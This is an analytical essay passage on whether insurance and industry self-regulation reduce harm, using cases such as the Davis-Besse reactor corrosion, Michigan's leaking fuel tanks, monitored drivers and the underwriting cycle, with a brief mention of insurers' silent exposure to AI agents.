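On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel, but the lid held. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. By then, INPO and NEIL had both existed for about two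 decades.

NRC inspectors later found evidence of the corrosion going back to at least 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 1999 workers had to clean deposits off the plant's air coolers nine times, though the coolers had needed no cleaning for several years before. The owner, FirstEnergy, admitted that its staff had noticed the separate problems but not connected them, and had failed to apply what the industry already knew about boric acid. Because the plant was fairly new, they expected the cracks to appear elsewhere first.

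Spreading that kind of knowledge is one of INPO's main jobs, so the failure was partly in using it. INPO would also have reviewed the plant about twice between 1998 and 2002. Its reviewers can't have been very alarmed, because INPO last gave any site a 5 in the late 1980s. Outsiders can't check whether they noticed the rust, because INPO shows its assessments only to the owners. In 1994, after the campaign group Public Citizen raised concerns, the NRC compared its own view of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them in "substantial agreement". That would have been reassuring at the time, but the NRC missed the corrosion too, and let the plant put off the shutdown that would have exposed it.

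NEIL, the insurer, appears in the record mainly after the event, when it and FirstEnergy went to arbitration over the loss. NEIL's 2014 policy covers only sudden events and excludes any condition that develops over time. If the earlier policy did the same, FirstEnergy needed to show that the hole had formed quickly. Consultants it hired concluded that the hole could have formed in a few weeks. In February 2007 NEIL wrote to FirstEnergy that this raised a safety concern, presumably because a hole that opens in weeks could appear between inspections. The NRC learned of the report only after that. It decided that the report contained nothing new and that the replacement lid did not use the same batch of metal. Still, NEIL had read the report because money was at stake, and it raised a question that FirstEnergy had not taken to the NRC.

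### When owners can be trusted to police one another

Trout, drawing on Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, attributes the success of self-regulation in nuclear power to peer pressure, the risk that one company could lose the public's trust for the whole industry, and the constant possibility that a regulator would step in. Having few companies also helps, because 26 chief executives can meet in one room. *Changing Business as Usual* questions whether oil companies could simply copy INPO, because there are many more of them, they keep moving to new places with new equipment, and they guard their technology from one another.

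It also gives two examples of self-policing with a weak regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks, and it ended the programme in 2008 after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Some of those utilities may well have been INPO members, which would suggest that the NRC's presence matters more than the character of the companies.

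INPO keeps its grades secret. Chief executives will probably discuss a bad grade more openly if newspapers can't print it, and INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems. But people who live near a plant can't see its grade. Around 2010, even NEIL could only look at the grades in INPO's office and did not get copies.

Critics also suspect INPO of leniency. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted it for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. About 80% to 90% of sites got a grade of 1 or 2, and many of the people grading them came from plants that would later be graded themselves. The high grades might equally mean that the plants were good. A former plant worker who commented on Devanney's article disliked INPO's visits at least as much as the NRC's, but said his colleagues would fight the NRC and "bend over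 backwards to please INPO".

Devanney himself complains that INPO is too strict and has no reason to weigh the cost of safety because it has no competitor. He thinks the big utilities that control it are unlikely to welcome new companies. NEIL's requirement of a good credit rating or collateral is also hardest on small firms. A start-up with an untried reactor would need insurance from a mutual that its established rivals own, and good grades from an institute whose board they fill. The rivals would have a legitimate reason to be wary, since they would help pay for the start-up's accidents, but the start-up could not easily tell that caution from a wish to keep it out.

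## Whether insurance lowers harm or encourages carelessness

American reactors ran better after their owners began to insure and inspect one another, but nobody knows how they would have run without insurance. The same uncertainty applies to boilers, mills and cities. Hartford's customers might have looked after their boilers better if nobody had promised to pay for an explosion. Premise 5 is that the insurer's efforts reduce total harm and not just the size of claims, and testing it means comparing insured people with uninsured ones.

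Suppose the factories in some trade injure 100 neighbours a year when uninsured. They buy insurance, nobody inspects them, their managers grow careless, and injuries rise to 130. The insurer then starts inspecting factories and charging the dangerous ones more, and injuries fall to 90. These measures prevented 40 injuries, but the net regulatory effect is a reduction of only 10, because insurance had caused the other 30. If injuries had fallen only to 110, the insurer could still truthfully report preventing 20 injuries, although insurance as a whole had added 10.

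### What insurers can do about it

Insurers limit carelessness mainly through pricing, deductibles, inspection, conditions of cover and refusal to insure. Trout adds two methods that affect a whole industry. Insurers can pay jointly for research, as American car insurers do through an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. They can also lobby the government for stricter rules, though British boiler insurers lobbied against such rules.

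In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff sort liability insurers' methods into seven categories, but the number of methods doesn't show whether they are strong enough.

Pricing and deductibles can reduce harm only when a company was not already taking enough care. A company that could pay for all the harm it causes, and that judges its risks correctly, already has good reason to be careful. If an insurer covers that company and sets a premium that tracks its behaviour perfectly, the company has the same reason to be careful as before, and harm does not fall. Other companies may take too little care because they could not pay for the harm, because their managers are overconfident, or because rivals would copy the results of their safety research. Trout calls these problems distortions, and argues that insurance can have a net regulatory effect only where they exist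 and the insurer is well placed to correct them.

### The case for outsourcing regulation, and the reply

Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* is mainly about information. Someone has to find out how dangerous an activity is, set a standard, check that people meet it and decide what they owe when they don't. *Outsourcing Regulation* argues that government regulators have no general advantage at these tasks, and the Cato Institute version adds that regulators aren't paid for performance. Insurers collect the same information to set prices and settle claims. In the areas the paper covers, the law does little more than determine who must pay, and private insurers do the rest.

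The best-known critics of the idea that insurance lowers harm are the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who named it the "regulation thesis". In Trout's summary, critics fault insurers for failing to cooperate, underpricing dangerous customers to win market share, and helping customers escape liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Neither side denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and when.

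Critics are also right that insurers' results should be compared with what would have happened without insurance. If there would be 100 injuries without insurance, coverage raises the number to 130, and the insurer's methods then lower it to 110, the insurer has undone only part of the harm its product caused. Calling that "regulation" overstates the achievement. Many success stories omit the number of injuries expected without insurance.

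Trout also separates reducing harm through insurance from a simpler benefit. Some owners buy insurance partly to get expert inspection, as Hartford's customers did. The inspection may prevent explosions, but the promise to pay may not contribute to that.

### Leaking fuel tanks

The best statistical evidence that insurers lower harm comes from petrol stations. In 1988 federal rules required American owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. They could buy at least $1 million of private cover or join a state fund that offered comparable protection. Most tanks at the time were bare steel, which rusts, and leaking fuel can force a town to close its wells.

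Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared three neighbouring states that set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

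Private insurers' premiums depended heavily on a station's underground tanks. In 1997, three insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 a year to cover a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For three bare steel tanks from 1975, two of them asked for $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused coverage. An owner replacing a tank could spend about $3,000 more on a double-walled one and save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

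| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

(The count of sites includes those that had closed.)

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998, but Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues credit private insurance with the difference, which amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average of $125,000 each, cleaning up those leaks would have cost about $400 million.

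This estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had further to fall. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, worth about $250 million, which is still a large effect.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks, since one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day, state officials inspected 30% to 40% of sites a year in both Michigan and Illinois, and soil testing was standard when a station was up for sale. Private insurance did not drive more stations out of business either, since the share of sites that closed was almost the same in both states.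 Michigan's owners seem to have dealt with their worst tanks early, while many in Illinois waited for the federal deadline.

But owners in all three states had insurance, so the study shows that insurance priced by risk works better than insurance at a flat price. That difference corresponds to the fall from 130 injuries in the factory example. The study doesn't show what tank owners would have done without insurance. They would probably have taken too little care, because a serious leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn, which makes many owners judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak therefore don't deter small firms enough.

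The insurers did this without sending engineers to every station. They set prices mainly from each tank's age, material, walls, contents and history, most of which an owner can report on a form.

### Funds that watch nobody

The state funds could have pressed owners to be careful too. They nominally required tanks to meet federal standards, and some could limit payment to owners who broke the rules. William Foskett, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not necessarily use this power. Owners and state legislators saw the money as an entitlement. Refusing payment also left fuel in the ground, which the funds existed to clean up.

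The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has the same weakness. Congress financed it mainly with a tax of a few cents on every barrel of oil, and companies pay the same rate whether their tankers are in good or bad condition. Companies that spill oil still owe for the damage, up to a legal cap, and the Coast Guard inspects tankers, but the fund itself adds no further check. It can't raise a careless company's tax or turn the company away, and if spills empty the fund, Congress has to find more money.

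Public ownership doesn't prevent a state from charging more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one private insurer charged $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a very old single-walled one, and a state could do the same. But it would then face opposition from the owners of old tanks, who had lobbied for the state funds because private insurance was expensive.

### Drivers, insured and watched

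The best-known evidence that insurance encourages carelessness comes from car insurance. Most American states made it compulsory in different years between 1970 and 1998. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to study drivers who bought insurance only because they had to. Just comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would mislead, because road deaths may affect who buys insurance.

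Laws requiring drivers to carry insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Using only the change that these laws produced, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point fall in uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%. This is moral hazard, since insured drivers took less care even though their own lives were at risk.

The two figures together imply that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5%. But the study's direct estimates of the laws' effect showed a small fall in deaths over the whole period and a small rise in the years around each law, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The study suggests a possible explanation, that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once it was illegal. It is therefore better evidence that cover makes some drivers careless than that compulsory insurance increases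 deaths, and even the 2% estimate lost its statistical significance when the analysis covered only the years around each law.

Before they could monitor driving, car insurers mostly priced by age, vehicle and accident record. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that offered new customers a device that plugged into the car and recorded mileage, speed, hard braking and night driving for up to six months. Safe drivers then got a discount. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

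Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who completed the monitoring programme were about 30% less likely to cause a claim while the device was in the car than they were afterwards. To get this figure, they subtracted the change over the same months among drivers who were never monitored. The drivers had apparently been careful because someone was checking, and the habit did not last after the device was removed.

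Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring. If 20% of customers cause 30% fewer claims, total claims fall by at most 6%. The reduction is probably smaller, because the volunteers were already safer than other drivers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, and this resistance is a difficulty for premise 4.

Jin and Vasserman's model also supports premise 2. The insurer kept the driving data to itself, so a rival couldn't easily pick out the safe drivers and offer them a lower price. They calculate that if the law forced the insurer to share the data, the insurer would offer smaller rewards and monitor fewer people.

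As with the fuel tanks, everyone in this study had insurance. The study shows that monitoring insured drivers makes them safer, but not whether monitored, insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones.

### Polluting factories in China

*New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compares Chinese firms that had to deal with pollution liability insurance with firms that did not, which was possible because China introduced the insurance at different times for different firms. The study found that firms put significantly less effort into treating polluted water after the insurance was introduced. The drop was smaller where officials supervised firms strictly, which suggests that insurers' checks cannot fully replace official supervision.

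Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied a Shenzhen rule that required electroplating and circuit-board factories to buy this insurance. They compared these factories with other industries and with a neighbouring city without the rule. Violations of environmental law fell by 0.48 per factory a year, or 72%. But only about half the factories bought the insurance, and those that did committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't.

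These results are more compatible than they seem. A fall of 0.48 violations a year is a 72% reduction only if factories started at about 0.67 and ended at about 0.19. If half were insured, the insured ones had roughly 0.23 violations a year and the others 0.14, both far below the starting rate. The threat of premiums based on their record may have made every factory more careful, while cover may have made the insured ones slightly less so. Cassidy and colleagues call their evidence for moral hazard suggestive. The 72% may also overstate the effect of insurance if city officials were watching these factories more closely for other reasons at the time.

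### Insurers who don't try

Nearly all American public companies buy insurance for their directors and officers, which pays when shareholders sue managers for misconduct. Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, based on interviews with brokers, underwriters and others in the business, found that these insurers don't check how companies are run, even though they stand to pay for fraud. According to Insurance Journal's summary (2007), the insurers neither required nor provided any help in preventing losses, though property and workers' compensation insurers commonly do. They also let customers pick their own lawyers and manage the claims.

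Baker and Griffith think this is partly because managers choose the policy and shareholders pay for it. Managers have good reason to want protection from lawsuits, but not to choose an insurer that will ask awkward questions.

Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, argues that long relationships with customers let insurers ignore even terrible management, because an insurer that pays a large claim can recover the money through higher premiums in later years. He proposes making companies change insurers regularly, so that the old insurer could not recover its loss this way.

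His argument exposes a weakness in premise 1. An insurer has a reason to inspect only to the extent that it can't recover what it pays out. Recovering the money through higher premiums does no great harm if the person who caused the loss pays them, as a petrol station owner does after a leak. In a large company, the shareholders pay them, and the managers who caused the loss may have left. Baker and Griffith's evidence comes from interviews and covers one kind of insurance, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that an insurer with money at stake will always monitor.

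### Fewer accidents or fewer successful lawsuits

A liability insurer pays only when the law makes its customer pay. Its expected claims are

A × q × D

where A is the number of accidents, q the share in which victims win compensation, and D the average payment. Cutting any of the three saves the insurer money, but a lower q helps none of the people who were hurt.

Suppose a chemical company has ten accidents a year, victims win in 40% of them, and the average payment is $500,000. The insurer should expect to pay $2 million a year. New valves costing $350,000 a year would prevent two accidents and save $400,000, so they are worth buying. Now suppose the insurer first pays for a cheap course that teaches staff what not to write in emails, and victims then win only 32% of the time. The course saves $400,000, but it also cuts the saving from the valves to $320,000, which is less than they cost,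 so preventing the two accidents is no longer profitable.

Cyber insurance can make it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Many cyber insurers supply customers with lawyers who take charge after a breach and hire the technical investigators. This makes it easier to argue that the investigators' findings are confidential legal advice, which people harmed by the breach can't demand in court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, which Trout cites, describes lawyers telling investigators not to make written recommendations. The hacked company may then not learn properly how to prevent another attack, and other companies learn nothing. Fire underwriters, by contrast, published their engineers' reports on city water mains.

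The lawyers are useful, since a company in the middle of a breach needs legal advice and fast technical help. But an insurer that steers an investigation this way lowers q and may raise A the following year.

Strict liability narrows the gap because victims don't have to prove that the chemical company was careless. They might then win 90% of the time, so preventing two accidents would save the insurer $900,000. Embarrassing emails about skipped maintenance would also matter much less. For these reasons, Trout argues that insurers do more good under strict liability, which he calls "no-fault" liability.

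The term is confusing because American "no-fault" car insurance laws do nearly the reverse. They limit a victim's right to sue and have each driver's own insurer pay instead. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these laws raised road deaths by about 6%, which is evidence against weakening liability but not against making it strict.

Companies can still contest claims under strict liability, because victims must show that the company's accident caused their illness, which is hard for a cancer that appears 20 years later. Good radiation records at reactors help with both safety and the defence against such claims, but an insurer faces a harder choice between the two when a customer's records are damaging.

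### Where insurance is most likely to help

Trout thinks insurers have the best chance of reducing harm when they write large policies for a few customers, specialise in the danger, and cover catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Some of these conditions have better support than others.

The best-supported condition for insurance to lower harm is that the insurer can observe what makes a customer risky and charge accordingly. Leaks fell in Michigan, where insurers could see a tank's age and material. Traffic deaths may have risen under car insurance, where insurers could not see how people drove, but when one car insurer monitored driving, claims fell only while the monitoring lasted. Shavell reached the same conclusion in theory, and this condition would explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

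Large policies give an insurer more reason to send inspectors, but they also leave the customer with less to lose. The evidence that size helps is anecdotal. For example, £100 boiler policies sometimes brought no inspection. Fuel tanks are a partial exception, because insurers reduced leaks through a price list while collecting a few thousand dollars or less from a typical station. Policy size probably matters most where an insurer can't judge the danger from a form.

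When an insurer has few customers, its inspectors can get to know each of them well. This was true of the reactor owners and the Factory Mutuals, the main examples of specialised insurers, but both groups also owned their insurer, faced a strong regulator, or both. No study has separated the effects of customer numbers, ownership and regulation, so the case for specialised insurers with few customers is only a reasonable inference from a handful of histories.

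For catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, the argument is mostly theoretical. Customers can punish a company whose products injure them by buying elsewhere, which leaves the insurer less to correct, but people living near a refinery have no such power. A company that has never had a disaster is also likely to underestimate its chances of one, and a disaster can cost more than it owns. There is some evidence on the last point. Trout cites research, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil drilling, as showing that companies too poor to pay for environmental damage take less care and that requiring them to hold insurance can help.

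None of the other studies described here involves a catastrophe. They measure leaking tanks, car crashes, untreated water and shareholder lawsuits because those happen often enough to count. A 20% reduction in fuel leaks is detectable within a few years in three states. At a rate of one meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years, the same reduction in meltdowns would prevent about one accident every 70 years across the 94 American reactors, which is too few to detect statistically.

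## Whether insurers themselves grow complacent

If meltdowns are too rare for researchers to measure an insurer's effect on them, they may also be too rare to hold the insurer's attention. Premise 6 is that an insurer keeps watching through the quiet years. If that is false, an insurer is no more permanent a monitor than anyone else. Underwriters live through the same uneventful years as the people they insure, while rivals try to take their customers.

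### The underwriting cycle

Insurers call a market soft when prices are falling and cover is easy to get, and hard when prices are rising and cover is scarce. The swing between the two is the underwriting cycle. Holzheu and Finucane, economists at the reinsurer Swiss Re, explain it in *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* (2021).

1. Insurers cut prices to win customers, and their profits shrink.
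2. After enough losses some of them offer less cover, and prices rise.
3. With less competition, insurers set stricter conditions and earn more.
4. The profits attract new capital, and the price-cutting starts again.

American fire insurers went through all four steps within a few years of the Chicago fire. Holzheu and Finucane add that underwriters tend to underestimate future losses after a hard market and overestimate them after a soft one. Because insurers base each year's price on the previous year's, these errors take years to correct.

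The insurance market is soft in 2026. *Large property rates fall 14.5%* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that large property owners received their steepest average price cut in a decade. In October, after a year of few catastrophes, Munich Re, which owns Hartford Steam Boiler, raised its profit forecast to €6.6 billion. *Low catastrophe losses drive Munich Re guidance raise ahead of soft renewal* (Rosanes, 2026) takes the low losses as a sign that prices will fall further in January 2027.

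An insurer that collects $10 million in premiums and pays $6 million in claims has $4 million left for staff, inspectors and profit. If prices fall by 14.5% and claims stay the same, it has $2.55 million left, more than a third less.

When cover gets cheaper, an insurer has less money to pay for inspections and less hold over customers, who can easily find another insurer that won't insist on repairs. Inspections are still worth as much, since a visit that prevents $500 in claims saves the insurer $500 whether the customer paid $1,000 or $855. Trout suggests that hard markets, when cover is expensive, give insurers both the money and the leverage to demand precautions.

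Insurers also loosen their conditions. In *Are property insurers repeating past market cycle mistakes?* (Snape, 2026), Munich Re executive Ed Leibrock says that conditions usually loosen only after prices have reached bottom, but that this time they are loosening while prices are still falling. Coastal property owners used to bear the first 5% or so of wind damage, and many now negotiate that down to 2% or 3%. If the percentage applies to the insured value, the owner of a hotel insured for $50 million would pay the first $1 million of storm damage at 2%, instead of the first $2.5 million at 5%, and would have less reason to strengthen the roof.

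Mildenhall (2018), in *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, argues that the traditional, predictable insurance cycle never existed, though prices do swing unpredictably. Holzheu and Finucane think catastrophes move prices less than people assume because investors quickly replace the lost capital, which suggests that the panic is milder. These doubts do little to support premise 6, since a lapse of attention is just as dangerous when nobody can predict it.

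Better models have not yet ended the swings between underwriting discipline and competition. Reinsurers hoped they would after the hurricanes of 2005, but many later became less disciplined as they competed for business, according to AM Best, quoted in Claims Journal's *Can Reinsurers Maintain Underwriting Discipline or Will 'Irrational' Competition Return?* (2026). Reinsurers' capital has grown from $607 billion in 2024 to an estimated $705 billion in 2026, and they need somewhere to use it. AM Best sees one reason for hope in that few new reinsurers have appeared this time to undercut the old ones.

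All of this evidence concerns prices and conditions, and there is less evidence on inspection itself. Boiler insurers kept up their spending on inspection into the late 1950s, but a shared price manual protected most of them from the worst of the competition.

### Terrorism at no extra charge

Before 11 September 2001, ordinary American business policies covered terrorism for no extra premium. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had reacted little. The market was also soft, meaning that competition kept premiums low. Commercial Risk's *Whatever happened to the underwriting cycle?* describes how hurricanes, windstorms and an earthquake between 1989 and 1994 pushed prices up, and how the high prices then drew in new capital. An insurer that charged for terrorism cover in the late 1990s would have been competing with rivals that included it at no extra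 charge.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of roughly $80 billion in total damage. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway put its share at about $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *Warren Buffett Explains $679M Loss, Gives Shareholders Update* (2001) reports that Buffett called covering terrorism without charging for it "a huge mistake" that he had allowed. Insurance Journal's *Buffett and 'The Noah Rule'* (2002) quotes a more damaging admission from his next annual letter. He wrote that "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does," and that he had foreseen such a disaster was possible but had done nothing about it.

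Insurers then went to the other extreme. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) reports that they were withdrawing because they believed nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. Both had been just as hard to estimate in August 2001, when the cover was free. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

It is less clear how much this hurt the economy. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of terrorism cover froze construction and grounded aviation. *New JEC Study Analyzes Scarcity and Cost of Terrorism Insurance*, from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, found in May 2002 that missing cover was stopping property deals and building projects across the country. But the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Insurance* reports that the direst predictions had not come true by early 2002, and that the push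 for legislation had lost momentum. Some projects clearly stalled, but the economy as a whole does not seem to have. Insurers came back in strength only after Congress agreed to share the losses.

Insurers ignored warnings that caused them only small losses, and after one that caused large losses, they left the market just when their customers most wanted someone to assess the danger. This is very close to the pattern of neglect and panic that insurance is supposed to prevent.

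### Deaths that life insurers had modelled

Life insurers did much better in the COVID-19 pandemic. They pay when people die, so they use records of past epidemics to estimate what a new one would cost. Solvency II, the European capital rules, requires insurers there to hold money against that cost. Suppose a life insurer has a million policies of $100,000 and must prepare for 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 customers in a year. It must have $150 million available, even if it has never had such a year.

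Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well, even though many more people died than usual. Luck probably helped, since the disease mostly killed people older than the typical buyer of life insurance. A pandemic that killed young parents, as the 1918 influenza did, would be a harder test.

Before COVID-19, business-interruption insurers, which replace the income of a business that has to close, had not foreseen governments closing whole economies for months. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, and some lost that argument in court. By 2021, estimates of the pandemic's cost to property and liability insurers worldwide ranged from $30 billion to $60 billion.

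The pandemic therefore surprised one part of the industry and not another, presumably sometimes within the same company. Life insurers, unlike the others, had an obvious reason to think about epidemics every year.

### Cyber attacks and the wrong policies

Cyber insurance pays for harm from hacking and computer failures. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that spread from company to company, cost insurers about $3 billion. Yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in earlier years, and prices stayed stable. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had priced catastrophic attacks fairly well.

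Cyber insurers paid only a small part of the insured loss from NotPetya. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* attributes about 85% of that loss to property policies that did not expressly cover cyber attacks. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning exposure to a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. When the insured loss stood at $2.7 billion, the trade publication Artemis reported that just over $300 million of it fell under cyber policies.

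The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, gives American cyber premiums as $1.89 billion in 2017. A $300 million claim is 16% of that, and a $3 billion claim would be nearly 160%, though the comparison is rough because NotPetya's victims were all over the world. Cyber insurers had a low loss ratio partly because other insurers paid. Their 32.4% ratio isn't a sign of accurate pricing either, since by Trout's rule of thumb a ratio below 40% suggests that the insurer is charging too much.

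Property insurers were slow to learn from it. Four years later, Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reported that in a once-in-a-century year, American property insurers still faced $12.5 billion in cyber losses that they neither expected nor charged for.

The average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, and the highest was 114.1%. The main cause was ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's files and demand payment. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and so counts the episode as another failure to foresee a pandemic.

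But the loss ratio had already climbed from 32.4% in 2017 to 44.6% in 2019. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected a loss ratio of 37% on policies written in 2015 and 129% on those written in 2019. The 2019 policies ran into 2020, so the pandemic explains some of that rise, but probably not all.

Insurers reacted quickly once they were losing money. Brokers reported price increases of 10% to 30% in late 2020. Insurers cut the maximum payout for some customers from $10 million to $5 million and began using software to check applicants' networks. They could have made those checks in 2018, when the losses were small.

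By 2025 the loss ratio was back up to 53%, its second rise in two years. This time insurers have not raised prices. *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026) quotes an AM Best analyst who says that price cuts are accelerating, and *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that prices had by then fallen for eight quarters in a row. These insurers know about the danger and can see their losses growing, but they are cutting prices because their rivals are.

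### Asbestos and the thirty-year wait

Insurers had no early asbestos losses to react to. Factories and shipyards used asbestos as insulation for decades, and people who breathed the fibres often became ill 20 to 50 years later. Older liability policies usually covered any injury that happened during the policy year, no matter when the victim sued. So an insurer that covered a factory in 1955 might get its first claim in 1985, after it had spent the premium and the underwriter had retired.

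By the time an asbestos claim arrived, no inspection could help, because the worker had already breathed the dust. Trout mentions that new scientific findings about asbestos made it hard for insurers to know which precautions would be worth the money. Even insurers that foresaw the claims would have had only a weak motive to prevent them, because at 5% interest they could cover a $1 million claim due in 1985 by investing about $231,000 in 1955.

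Many liability policies now cover only claims made during the policy year. That protects insurers from a repeat of their asbestos losses, but it also removes most of their reason to look for harm that will take decades to appear.

### Dangers they had thought of and dangers they had not

Trout concludes from cyber attacks, pandemics, reactors and terrorism that insurers are good at pricing "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but cannot measure well, but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", dangers they never considered. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee these dangers either. On this view, the main difficulty is getting insurers to recognise a danger at all. Before the year 2000, newspapers were full of predictions that old computers would fail at midnight, and insurers excluded the losses and pressed customers to fix their systems.

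This may be judging by hindsight, with a danger labelled known if the insurer copes and unknown if the insurer is ruined. A fair test would sort the cases by what insurers had written down before the loss.

| Danger | What insurers had done beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic deaths | Modelled them and held capital | Life insurers coped |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Charged nothing, and often thought they had excluded them | Large unexpected claims |
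| Terrorism | Covered it free | $32.5 billion in claims, then withdrawal |
| Cyber attacks, under cyber policies | Charged for them and limited the cover | Profits in 2017, heavy losses in 2020 |
| Cyber attacks, under property policies | Charged nothing | About $2.5 billion of NotPetya's cost |

The pattern holds, but good outcomes depended on whether somebody had to put a number on the danger, as a price or an amount of capital, and not on whether anyone had thought of it. Buffett had thought of a disaster like 11 September, and an insurer that believed its policy excluded pandemics must have thought of pandemics. Anyone with access to the policies and accounts can check before a disaster whether somebody had to put a number on it.

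Trout and colleagues warn that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, is silent cover in ordinary business policies. If the pattern holds, the insurers who wrote those policies will be surprised, and those who sell separate AI cover will do better.

Putting a number on a danger isn't enough, however. Insurers priced cyber attacks in 2019, but too low. The long record with reactors is also weak support, since the price of that cover may mostly be a charge for tying up capital. Trout chose only a few cases and already knew their outcomes, so the rule is a sensible guess with some evidence behind it.

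Managers also have a financial reason to ignore a risk estimate they already have. Trout lists one estimate that an American cyber catastrophe with an insured cost of $30 billion would happen once in 250 years. That adds $120 million a year to expected claims, less than 2% of the $7.5 billion that American cyber insurers collected in 2025. A manager who leaves it out can charge slightly less than a rival who includes it, and has a 96% chance of going ten years without such a catastrophe.

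### What has kept insurers watching

Capital rules are the best answer to that manager, because they bind the rivals too. If every life insurer has to hold money against a pandemic, none can win customers by forgetting about it. Trout notes that such rules also make insurers worry about their survival earlier, since regulators start to intervene once an insurer's capital falls below set levels, well before it runs out. But the rules cover only what the regulator has listed, and the list did not include terrorism on the scale of 2001 or long lockdowns.

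Compulsory disaster scenarios can widen the list of disasters insurers consider. Lloyd's requires the insurers in its market to estimate what a set of imagined disasters would cost them, so they have to produce a figure before any accident happens. It has also published scenarios, including a 2015 study of a cyber attack on the American power grid that could cost the economy about $1 trillion over five years. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and British and American authorities to commission similar scenarios for AI. It matters that somebody outside the company picks the disasters, since managers would be tempted to pick ones the company could survive. A scenario only predicts a loss and doesn't prepare the insurer for it, so it probably helps most when a capital requirement follows from it.

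Yearly renewal gives insurers a regular reason to reassess a risk and a chance to change the price or decline to renew. But until 2001 they renewed policies every year that covered terrorism at no extra charge. Rivals also make their offers at renewal, so in a soft market prices fall whether or not anyone has reassessed the risk.

Permanent engineers are better at guarding against complacency because they collect evidence even when there are no claims. Hartford's inspectors did this by counting defects, and engineers at FM and American Nuclear Insurers do the same. But engineers help only with the dangers they inspect for, and a boiler inspector would not have noticed that the factory's policy also covered terrorism.

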